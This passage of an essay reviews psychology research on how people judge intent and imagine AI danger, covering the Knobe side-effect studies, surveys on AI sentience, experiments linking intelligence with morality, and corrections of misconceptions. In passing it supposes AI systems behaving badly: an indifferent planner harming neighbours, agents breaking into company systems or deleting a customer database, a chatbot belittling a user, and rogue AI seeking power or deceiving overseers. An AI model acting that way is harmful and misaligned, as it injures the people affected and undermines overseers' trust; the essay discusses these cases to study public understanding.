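The wording of the sentences could also suggest intention, since "she broke the vase" makes the woman the subject of an active verb. Moore and Pope (2014), whose experiment Eisenkoeck describes, avoided this by using video. They showed a hand with one finger strapped to a key, and told viewers that either the person pressed the key or a hidden pulley pulled the finger down. Every clip showed the same movement, made by the pulley, yet viewers called it intentional 64 percent of the time. This looks like a real bias, though viewers may have relied on their experience that people usually press keys themselves.

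Some of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of act. In five studies, Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that people saw simple, concrete behaviour as intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind, but that this information did affect their judgement of behaviour described more abstractly. If this carries over to AI, people may assume that an agent sent an email on purpose, but consider what it was trying to do before deciding whether it ruined someone's reputation on purpose.

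There is much better evidence that people judge intent differently depending on whether an outcome is good or bad than that they have a general bias toward seeing intent. The general bias is small and appears in only some experiments, so it can't explain much about the fear of hostile machines, and it would be an exaggeration to tell an audience that human brains automatically see intent everywhere.

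### The chairman who did not care

In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe concluded that people call an outcome intentional only if the person was trying to bring it about. Knobe later judged this conclusion too hasty in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is identical, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

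The chairman states the same attitude in both stories. Of the people who read about harm, 82 percent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77 percent said he had *not* helped it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77 percent of participants said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70 percent said he had not moved them out intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

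The result has held up well. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. 90.5 percent called the harm intentional, and 92.5 percent said the help was not. *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* reports the same pattern in children as young as four, appearing as soon as they understand what it means not to care about something. *The Group Knobe Effect* found it for groups as well as individuals.

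At least one study clearly failed to replicate the effect. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 scenarios to 416 Iranian university students and did not find it. Only 26 students read each scenario, but the result still gives reason not to assume that the pattern holds for every audience and every story.

The chairman is the indifferent factory planner in human form, and most people say that he did the harm on purpose.

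### Why people call it intentional

Knobe's first explanation was that people are readier to blame than to praise, and that this affects what they count as intentional. He later gave more importance to expectations. People expect a decent person to be reluctant to harm the environment, so a man who doesn't mind harming it is too favourable towards the harm. They also expect a decent person to want to help the environment, so a man who is just as indifferent to helping it isn't favourable enough towards the help.

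The main rival explanation is that people know the harm was not intentional, but say it was because denying it would sound like an excuse for the chairman. *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* (Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler) discusses the best evidence for this view, an experiment by Lindauer and Southwood (2021). Participants rated the statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserves blame. They accepted it about as readily as other participants accepted that the helpful chairman had not helped intentionally. The effect seemed to disappear once people could blame him in another way.

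Sytsma and colleagues object that the statement combines several claims, so someone might agree with all of it only because that was the one way to blame the chairman. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, one for each combination of intentional or not and responsible or not. About 52 percent put first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was responsible, while 21 percent put first the statement that he did not harm it intentionally but was responsible. Both statements let people blame him, so a wish to blame can't explain the preference. In a second study, 250 people rated the statements, and the preference for "intentionally" fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence against the rival view is therefore good but not overwhelming.

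In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German offer an explanation in which people are not mistaken. They suggest that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. The factory planner, for example, would have chosen plan A if it had cared enough about the neighbours, so the harm from plan B depended on its lack of concern. If plan B had benefited the neighbours instead, a caring planner would have chosen it too, so concern would have made no difference to the outcome.

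Other philosophers suspect that people attribute attitudes to the chairman that the story doesn't mention. For a teacher this is the worst possibility, because some listeners would then hear "he doesn't care" as a polite description of something worse. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that a single explanation fits everyone. In their sample, the strength of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the person held a managerial position.

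### Why "it didn't mean to" can fail

These findings suggest that a natural correction can fail to teach people what indifference is. A teacher who wants to explain that an AI system could harm people without malice may say that it wouldn't mean to. But suppose the listener has just heard that the system predicted the harm and went ahead because the harm didn't matter to it. By ordinary standards, that is doing it on purpose, so she may reject the correction as an excuse. Or she may accept it, conclude that the harm was an accident, and expect engineers to fix it like any other fault.

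An explanation would be clearer if it left out the word "intentional" and described what the system would have done in other circumstances. The system would have chosen the same plan if the side effect had been good for people, and it would not have given up anything to hurt them. This description separates indifference from malice without requiring listeners to change how they use an everyday word. It works only if the system foresaw the harm, as the chairman did. A system that failed to recognise the harm needs a different explanation, and Knobe's stories provide no evidence about how people would judge it.

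For the same reason, someone who says that an AI harmed people "on purpose" may not have a misconception. Knobe did not ask whether the chairman hated the environment, and many of the people who blamed him might well have said no. That would fit diSessa's view that people already know a lot about harm done without hatred.

### Blaming and punishing AI

People do not judge every machine as they judge the chairman. Kegel and Ghanem, in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared reactions to good and bad side effects caused by a human, an android robot and a less human-looking humanoid robot. The Knobe effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. Perhaps people expect no particular attitude from an obvious machine, so they don't hold its indifference against it. If so, "it didn't mean to" may be a worse correction for systems that seem human than for those that don't. A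 chatbot has no body but talks like a person, so it is hard to guess how people would judge it.

When people describe bad behaviour by chatbots, they usually start with errors and annoyances rather than hostility. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about large language models. While the questions were general, only about a third of them mentioned bad behaviour, and they mostly complained about invented facts and unwanted interruptions. One said that Microsoft's Copilot felt "very needy". Another recalled a chatbot confidently explaining how to jump-start a car while leaving out necessary steps. Banks then showed them invented conversations in which an AI did worse things, such as suggesting to a discouraged user that he might be a failure. Across these cases, participants criticised the AI both for failing at the task and for behaving badly towards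 people. The group was small and leaned liberal, but the study shows that people can explain a machine's bad behaviour as a malfunction, which they seldom do with one another.

That explanation does not stop people from blaming AI systems. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of the research, describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which participants agreed that a robot knew harm would occur, and did not regard "knew" as a figure of speech. The review also reports that people usually blame a human more than an AI for the same act. Banks, summarising other studies, says people generally blame AI more. Both may be right about the studies they cite, since the result could easily depend on the act and on how researchers ask about blame.

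Who gets the blame has practical consequences. Ungless and colleagues note the worry that companies will use AI to distance themselves from harm they are responsible for. Air Canada tried something like this in a case about its chatbot and lost. People who have learned to see the machine as the culprit may be easier to persuade that the company is not to blame.

People's judgements of AI and humans differ more sharply when it comes to punishment. In studies by Lima and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues discuss, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. Yet most were unwilling to let an AI own anything or act independently, which would leave it with nothing to lose. They also doubted that punishment would deter an AI or give it what it deserved, and thought punishment could only help to reform it. In an experiment by Ferdig and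 Mishra, people who discovered that a computer had cheated them when dividing a sum of money gave up part of their own share so that the computer would get less. Afterwards they recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Anger at a machine is therefore poor evidence that someone believes it has feelings or bears a grudge, and explaining that it has neither may not address what the person actually thinks.

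## What people assume about intelligent, conscious and autonomous machines

The way people usually explain behaviour shows how someone could come to imagine a hostile machine, but researchers have to ask the public to find out how many people do. So far they have mostly asked about related matters, such as what AI is, whether it has feelings and how much people trust it. Unlike most research on misconceptions, these studies are about AI itself, although the experiments among them use imaginary machines.

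### Robots, tools and friends

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), published before ChatGPT appeared, reported a survey that asked 1,078 British adults how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 percent mentioned computers doing something like thinking or making decisions, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Almost 8 percent expressed anxiety, though the question was only about what AI is, and some wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. Films may still have influenced the others, since people seldom say where a mental picture comes from.

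Cave and colleagues also asked about eight hopes and fears. They called one of the fears "uprising", meaning that people's own AI-enabled power turns against them, and 30 percent of respondents thought it likely to come true. But the statement respondents read was only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Someone could agree with that while imagining computers that hate people, are indifferent to them, or merely beat them at chess.

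More recently, in *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected almost 11,800 usable answers, which they sorted into 20 groups, first with software that compares meanings and then by hand. The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). Assistants and robots followed at 8 percent each. Only 57 people (0.5 percent) compared AI to a thief, usually because it copies people's work or threatens their jobs.

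The researchers then measured how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. For example, for "AI is a teacher", a language model estimated whether "he is a teacher" or "it is a teacher" was more probable. The metaphor counted as human-like if the version with the human pronoun was more probable. To score warmth, they compared the meaning of each answer with lists of words that people associate with warmth or coldness. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period and average warmth by 41 percent, while perceived competence fell by 8 percent. Every group of metaphors, including the robots, was warm on average except the thief.

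Judging by these answers, the public doesn't seem preoccupied with hostile machines. But Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, not what it might do, and a person who calls today's AI a helpful assistant could still expect a later one to rebel. Their warmth scores are also crude, since "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both counted as warm. Averages over hundreds of answers should be more reliable than individual scores, though they may hide exceptions. One participant described danger without hatred fairly well by comparing AI to a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

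### Do people think AI is already conscious?

Researchers who study beliefs about machine consciousness usually ask about sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. The main American source is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, or AIMS. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that 19 percent of adults in 2023 said some AI was already sentient, 42 percent said none was, and 39 percent were not sure.

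*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports almost the same figures for the next wave, in late 2024: 17 percent yes, 45 percent no and 38 percent unsure. AI has changed a great deal in the two years since then.

That year the researchers also put the questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, an online platform where researchers recruit paid participants. Only 11 percent thought sentient AI existed, and 64 percent thought it did not. The two samples differed on 82 percent of survey items. People on Prolific saw less risk in AI and had more experience with it. Sixty-four percent had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent of the nationally representative sample. Differences in age, sex, income and politics explained little of the gap. This matters because Cheng and colleagues also recruited on Prolific, as did the researchers who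 ran the main experiments on how people judge intelligent and sentient machines.

Whether people think a chatbot is sentient doesn't show whether they understand the danger from AI. Those who say yes may be wrong about sentience without being wrong about danger. Someone who dismisses AI risk because computers can't hate anyone would say no, but so might an engineer who worries about badly chosen goals. Attitudes to policy are just as ambiguous. In the 2024 representative sample, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Some of them may fear that a sentient machine would harm people, while others may worry that it would be mistreated.

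### By what route would AI do harm?

No published survey appears to have asked the public how an AI system would come to do serious harm, with hostility and indifference as separate answers. The share of people who think the harm would come from hostility has therefore not been measured.

Several researchers have come close to measuring these assumptions. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked about 1,500 British adults to say in their own words what might cause human extinction, but a respondent who writes "AI" doesn't explain how AI would cause it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the expert survey, includes one respondent's comment that the most pressing risk is unethical corporations, not an "evil AI" destroying humanity. At least one expert therefore believes that the evil machine is a popular idea, but this expert may have got that impression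 from films and headlines, so the comment is weak evidence of what the public assumes.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models to choose the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe from four options: malicious use, a race between competitors, organisational risks and rogue AI. Even if researchers put this question to the public, the answers would not reveal who pictures a hostile machine. In malicious use, the malice belongs to the people who misuse AI. Rogue AI includes systems that pursue flawed objectives to an extreme, seek power or deceive their overseers, but the option does not specify whether such a system would care about the people it harmed.

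The closest evidence of what people assume about such machines comes from those who dismiss the danger. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts people's reasons for disagreeing. In 5.0 percent of the responses, people said that AI could not cause harm, typically because it would not be sentient or have emotions, and in 2.9 percent they dismissed the fear as science fiction.

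The 5.0 percent is only about 17 people, since two respondents made up 0.6 percent, but their answers show that some members of the public believe a machine has to feel something before it can hurt anyone. The true share is probably higher, because respondents chose which reasons to mention, and the most common one was that other problems are more important. Someone can assume that a dangerous machine must have feelings without thinking to say so.

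### Does cleverness bring kindness?

Researchers have much better evidence about the hope that intelligent machines will be good. In 2026, Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, reported nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered all nine, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not quietly choose the most flattering results.

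In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had tested Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence and found it extremely high, some read that the experts had found it very low, and the rest read about his or its morality instead. Participants had to assume that the experts were right. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be. For both Tom and OmegaAI, people who read about extremely high intelligence gave higher morality ratings than people who read about very low intelligence.

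In another study, participants first rated either Tom or OmegaAI, described as having very low intelligence. They then read that the character had quickly become superhumanly intelligent, Tom through a breakthrough pill or OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points, and ratings of OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

"Moral" is ambiguous, though. A con artist may understand why people disapprove of fraud and commit it anyway. If participants meant only that a more intelligent AI would understand morality better, they were probably right. Myers and Everett therefore split morality into competence and motivation. Moral competence was the ability to understand moral norms, predict when an action would turn out well or badly, and explain why it was right or wrong. Moral motivation was caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.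 The researchers also told participants to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. This is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence in his orthogonality thesis.

In the first study to combine this split with a breakthrough, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after it. The table shows the approximate average change in their ratings, in points on the seven-point scale.

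| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The gain in intelligence raised expectations of competence most, as it should. But participants also expected it to increase moral motivation, and this effect was larger for OmegaAI (*d* = 1.07) than for Tom (*d* = 0.56). *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it is not directly comparable with the *g* that researchers use for differences between two groups. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86 percent of participants would have rated OmegaAI's moral motivation higher after the breakthrough, and about 71 percent would have rated Tom's higher.

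It seems safe to say that people link intelligence with good motives, but the evidence that they do so more readily for machines is weaker. The difference between Tom and OmegaAI did not appear when separate groups read about high and low intelligence. It also disappeared in the last study, in which 365 people used a slider to show how much the breakthrough would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to increase by about the same amount for both.

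One could object that the starting point made the result almost inevitable. An AI of very low intelligence can hardly be concerned about fairness, because it doesn't know what fairness is. Participants may have reasoned, correctly, that caring about people requires some intelligence, without thinking that more intelligence always brings more care. In two of the pilot studies, however, the AI began at about the level of real models at the time, and participants still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent. But the pilots did not separate competence from motivation, so they only partly answer the objection.

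Another possibility is that people assumed OmegaAI's developers would make it ethical. Myers and Everett doubt this because participants read only about an advance in intelligence, and they reacted to Tom in a similar way. A simple halo effect, in which one good quality makes something seem good in every respect, doesn't fit well either, because it doesn't explain why competence rose so much more than motivation. Myers and Everett also mention an experiment by Koverola and colleagues with the opposite result, in which people saw humans as less moral after reading that brain technology had raised their intelligence to superhuman levels. Perhaps tampering with a human brain seems unnatural in a way that improving a computer doesn't.

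All the main studies used British volunteers from Prolific. The team collected the data in 2023, according to the published data record, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026). Few participants can have had much experience with capable AI agents by then, and people who have since read about such agents breaking into companies' systems may be less hopeful.

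### How trust and danger can rise together

Myers and Everett did not consistently find that people expected a more intelligent AI to be safer, as they might if they thought it would be kinder. In the study with 362 people, the breakthrough made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous, but the evidence was weak (*d* = −0.17). In several other studies, intelligence made no difference to how dangerous OmegaAI seemed. In the last study, people expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) and more dangerous (*d* = 0.46).

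People can trust an AI more as it becomes more intelligent and also consider it more dangerous, without contradicting themselves. Suppose a woman gives a weak AI a 10% chance of misbehaving and thinks it would do 10 units of damage if it did. She expects 10% × 10 = 1 unit of damage on average. Then she hears that the AI has become far more intelligent. She concludes that it will behave better and lowers the chance to 5%, but she also realises that it could now do 100 units of damage. She now expects 5% × 100 = 5 units on average. She trusts the AI more because she thinks it is half as likely to misbehave, but she considers it five times as dangerous.

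Her assumption about good behaviour still halves her estimate of the danger, because she would have expected 10 units of damage if she had left the chance at 10 percent. Myers and Everett suggest that something like this explains their mixed results. Greater capability makes an AI seem more dangerous, the good motives that people read into it make it seem less so, and either effect can be larger. A teacher therefore can't conclude that a worried listener has avoided the error, since someone can be alarmed by a superintelligent AI and still be too confident that it will mean well.

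In the same research, people trusted an immoral Tom less than an immoral OmegaAI. Myers and Everett suggest that people may find it less natural to think of an AI as deliberately cruel, and may instead see an immoral AI as failing to understand right and wrong. If so, fewer people could be imagining malicious AI than experts fear. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants whether they imagined cruelty.

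### When the inference is right for the wrong reason

People who expect cleverer AI to behave better have some evidence for this. Myers and Everett acknowledge that, among the AI systems people use, the more capable ones tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also look for ways to make the model misbehave and then try to fix those problems. A capable model that never had this training, or has had it removed, does not behave as well.

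A person who expects next year's chatbot to be politer and more careful than this year's may well be right. Her belief becomes a misconception if she thinks that intelligence itself causes the improvement, and uses this to predict what other systems will do. She would misjudge a powerful model released without safety training, or one from a company that cut corners to keep up with a competitor. Myers and Everett add that the belief could undermine itself, because voters and politicians who assume that intelligence brings safety automatically have less reason to insist on the work that produces it.

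They also argue that safety training makes a model behave in ways people approve of, which is not the same as giving it concern for human welfare. Researchers disagree about what training does to a model's goals, and participants may have used "motivated" loosely, as people do when they say that a thermostat wants the room warmer. However that disagreement is resolved, it is still an error to believe that making a system better at achieving its goals will by itself make it give more weight to people.

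### A machine that feels and a machine that acts alone

Films often show machines gaining feelings and a will of their own at the same time. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two, defining autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

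Participants read different versions of a story about a cool breeze entering Corion's room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead, while the non-autonomous one stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Participants then rated how much of a mind Corion had and how much they agreed with statements about AI in general, such as that it may be harmful to future generations.

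The first experiment varied only autonomy, and the second only sentience. Autonomy raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 28 points out of 100, and sentience raised them by about 45. Each also made AI in general seem a little more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations for autonomy and 0.32 for sentience, so at this stage sentience looked at least as threatening as autonomy.

But participants had assumed details they had not read. Those who read only that Corion had feelings also rated it about 37 points more autonomous, and those who read only that it was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient. The third experiment therefore told 741 people explicitly whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, covering all four combinations. The fourth did the same with 1,451 people without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience".

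In both of these experiments, sentience still had a much larger effect than autonomy on how much of a mind people saw in Corion. But sentience no longer had a detectable effect on how harmful AI seemed, while autonomy had a small one, roughly 0.24 standard deviations in the third experiment and 0.11 in the fourth.

One explanation from Pauketat and colleagues is that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment because people assumed that a feeling machine would also act on its own. The extra threat disappeared once people read that it couldn't. Another possibility is that the news had changed, since ChatGPT had come out before the third experiment. The contrast between autonomy and sentience is also easy to exaggerate, because the effect of autonomy in the largest experiment only just reached statistical significance, and an effect that reaches significance is not necessarily larger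 than one that misses it. Still, in an earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite, people who read that a robot was autonomous also saw it as a greater threat to human safety, jobs and identity.

### Does AI have to wake up first?

In these experiments, Corion's autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful even when people read explicitly that Corion had no feelings. This is evidence that the average participant didn't fear AI only because it might become conscious, as people who explain AI risk often assume the public does. A teacher who spends an hour explaining why computers aren't conscious may be addressing a possibility that worries listeners less than she thinks.

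In a pilot study, Pauketat and colleagues had people rank the capacities they associated with sentience. Feelings ranked high, but the list also included free will and self-awareness. Free will was also among the main capacities people associated with autonomy. A listener who says that AI will "wake up" may therefore mean that it will start to feel things, or that it will start to act without waiting for instructions. The second idea is much closer to what researchers worry about. A teacher who corrects the first will confuse someone who meant the second. She can find out which one the listener means by asking what the machine would do differently after it woke up.

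The autonomous Corion, which dropped the goal people had given it and chose another, could mislead people into fearing only machines that abandon their instructions. They would then overlook harm from a machine that follows its instructions, such as the planner that fills a factory's neighbourhood with smoke while pursuing exactly the goal it received. Nobody appears to have tested how many people think this way. A test would need a version of Corion that, on its own initiative, harms other people in pursuing its assigned goal.

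Average ratings are also limited evidence. Participants rated the harm from AI in general, and many may have been thinking about jobs or privacy. The average could rise slightly even if a large minority believed that a machine without feelings is harmless. Some people evidently do believe this, since they gave it to Rethink Priorities as their reason for rejecting the statement on extinction. To measure the belief, researchers would have to ask directly whether a system with no feelings could do serious harm, and why.

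There is even less evidence that people think a mere tool can't be dangerous. Tools were one of the two most common metaphors for AI that Cheng and colleagues collected, but people who compare AI to a Swiss Army knife know that knives can hurt them. In the fourth experiment with Corion, people who read about an assistant that could neither feel nor turn itself on did not rate AI as significantly less harmful than did people who read about any other version. If many participants had thought that tools were safe, the difference might have been clearer, although they were rating AI in general.

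The evidence that each error is common is therefore very uneven, and it is strongest for a hopeful belief.

| Error | Closest evidence | Strength of evidence that it is common |
|---|---|---|
| AI must be hostile to do serious harm | No survey separates hostility from indifference. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected are mostly warm. | Very weak: nobody has measured it |
| AI must be conscious to do serious harm | Rethink Priorities found a few people who say so. Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy makes AI seem more harmful even without feelings. | Weak: some people believe it, but their number is unknown |
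| Greater intelligence makes AI kinder | Myers and Everett found that people expect better motives from a more intelligent AI. | Fairly strong for British volunteers judging imaginary AI, and untested for real systems |
| A tool cannot be dangerous | About 10 percent of the metaphors describe AI as a tool, but say nothing about whether tools are safe. | Very weak: nobody has asked directly |

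## Why first intuitions survive correction

People can learn a correct idea and still keep the misconception it was meant to replace. Someone who once thought that a dangerous machine must be hostile may learn to explain why an indifferent one could also be dangerous, yet still think of hostility first when she reads that an AI has done something terrible. Psychologists have found this pattern in people who have learned science, and a similar one in people who have read a correction to a news story. None of their experiments was about AI, so applying the findings to beliefs about AI is an inference.

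### Old and new ideas side by side

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether learning completely replaces old ideas, so that an adult who knows the earth goes round the sun keeps no trace of the childhood belief that the sun moves. They asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun".

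Across ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, the students got an average of about 84 percent right on statements that agreed with first intuitions and 63 percent on statements that conflicted with them. They were also slower on the conflicting statements in every subject, by 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight. A larger version of the study, published in 2012, tested 150 students, according to Scientific American.

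The errors alone are weak evidence that old ideas survive. The students scored 47 percent on conflicting statements about evolution, no better than guessing, so many had probably never learned the theory. A few statements are also debatable, such as "Fire is composed of matter," which the researchers counted as false though a flame is largely hot gas. The delays are more convincing because they remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. A student who answers correctly but takes longer seems to have an old idea to overcome.

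First intuitions could survive correction just because of everyday language, since people talk about sunrise and not about the earth turning. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, measured how often the words in each statement occur together and how well the statement fits an intuitive theory. Both measures helped predict how 134 students performed on the statements, but fit with an intuitive theory explained three to five times more of the variation.

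More education doesn't seem to remove the conflict. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, gave 25 physicists statements from their own field. The physicists got 96 percent right when intuition and physics agreed and 81 percent when they conflicted. On the conflicting statements, they also took about 0.6 seconds longer, and brain scans showed more activity in frontal areas that neuroscientists associate with holding back a response. But those areas are active in many kinds of difficult thinking, so the scans can't show that the physicists were suppressing a childhood idea.

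Teaching still helps people answer correctly. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (2024), Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and refuted a common misconception. The gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements on the tutorial's subject shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The tutorial did not speed up responses to the counterintuitive statements beyond the improvement that came with practice. Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to favour the scientific answer but can't avoid its conflict with intuition altogether. For most purposes, a delay of about a tenth of a second matters much less than a wrong answer.

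### Scientists in a hurry

If an old idea survives and people have to suppress it, they should fall back on it when they have no time to think. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested this in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), using explanations that give nature a purpose, such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light". Physical scientists reject such explanations when they have time to think. Some scientists in the experiment had only 3.2 seconds for each statement, while others had no time limit.

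The hurried scientists were 14 percentage points less accurate on the purpose statements, but only 3 points less accurate on control statements that were plainly true or false. Rottman et al. (2017) found similar drops of 14 and 6 points among adults in China. This suggests the tendency doesn't depend on a Western religious upbringing.

Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, doubt that these experiments uncover a hidden belief in purpose. They suspect that hurried people accept more false statements of every kind. In their first study, with 273 people recruited online, time pressure raised acceptance of purpose statements from 38 to 55 percent. It also raised acceptance of plainly false statements, such as the claim that houses have doorbells to make dogs bark, from about 5 to 14 percent.

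Which increase is larger depends on the measure. Acceptance of purpose statements rose by more percentage points, but acceptance of plainly false statements almost tripled. The effect of time pressure in standard deviations was also larger for the false statements, both in this study and in a second one with students. Roberts and colleagues also found that people with no time limit accepted purpose statements no faster than they rejected them, although a default belief should be quicker to accept than to reject.

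Purpose statements may also be appealing for the simpler reason that a thing's form seems to suit its supposed function. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* reports five studies with 843 participants, in which people judged such explanations partly by this fit. They were more likely to accept an unjustified explanation when the fit was good, whether or not they were in a hurry.

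There is good evidence that haste makes people accept bad explanations, including people who should know better, but much less evidence that it reveals their underlying beliefs. There is a similar dispute over Rosset's experiments on hurried judgements of intention.

### Using information one knows is false

People also keep using information in their reasoning after finding out that it is false, even if they learned it only minutes earlier. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

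In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 81 students short messages about a warehouse fire. Most read an early message saying that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet. Some of these students later read that the closet had been empty. Others read this correction and also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which pointed to arson. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the flammable materials.

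| What the students read | Average number of answers relying on the flammable materials |
|---|---|
| Flammable materials, no correction | 4.32 |
| Flammable materials, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 |
| Flammable materials, then "the closet was empty" and evidence of arson | 2.60 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 |

The false information led students to give about 2.2 more answers than they otherwise would have (4.32 − 2.10). Denying it removed only 8 percent of that increase, while denying it and supplying another cause removed 77 percent. Even then, students who had read about the materials mentioned them far more often than students who had not.

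Later research suggests that corrections usually work better than the bare denial did here. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, a small effect of misinformation remained after correction (a correlation of −0.05). Corrections worked less well when people had met the false claim several times or when the correction came late. Both conditions apply to a belief about robots that someone has picked up from decades of films.

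Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work against misinformation about science. After Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis with discouraging results, Butler and colleagues replied that corrections are effective. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their broad analysis in *Reply to*. It had combined several kinds of study, including research on the continued influence effect.

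### A missing cause or a missing memory?

One explanation of the effect is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's mental model, her inner picture of what happened. The flammable materials explained the explosions and the toxic smoke. Once she removes them from the model, she has no explanation for either, and she may prefer a discredited explanation to having none.

Another of Johnson and Seifert's experiments supports this. Some students read that the warehouse closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold the same flammable materials. Most remembered what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers involving such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet, and then that they were not, averaged 3.40. The materials had to be a possible cause of the fire, not just something the students had read about.

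The other explanation is failed retrieval, in which people recall the false information without the correction. Of the warehouse students who read only the denial, 95 percent could recall it, so they had not simply forgotten it. But a person can remember a correction when asked about it and still not think of it while answering a question about smoke. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes the two explanations as complementary, and both may well be right.

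The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the correction leaves a gap in the learner's understanding of what caused something, the teacher should supply another cause. If the problem is retrieval, she should state the false idea and the correction together, so that remembering one brings back the other. In the experiments reported in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, supplying another cause consistently reduced the misinformation's influence, and adding a direct denial of the false claim eliminated it under some conditions.

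### What "AI isn't evil" leaves out

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer database, and an employee assumes that it turned against the company. An engineer tells her that AI isn't evil. She may believe him, but she still doesn't know why the agent deleted the database. If the mental-model explanation is right, she will tend to keep explaining the deletion by the motive she has just rejected.

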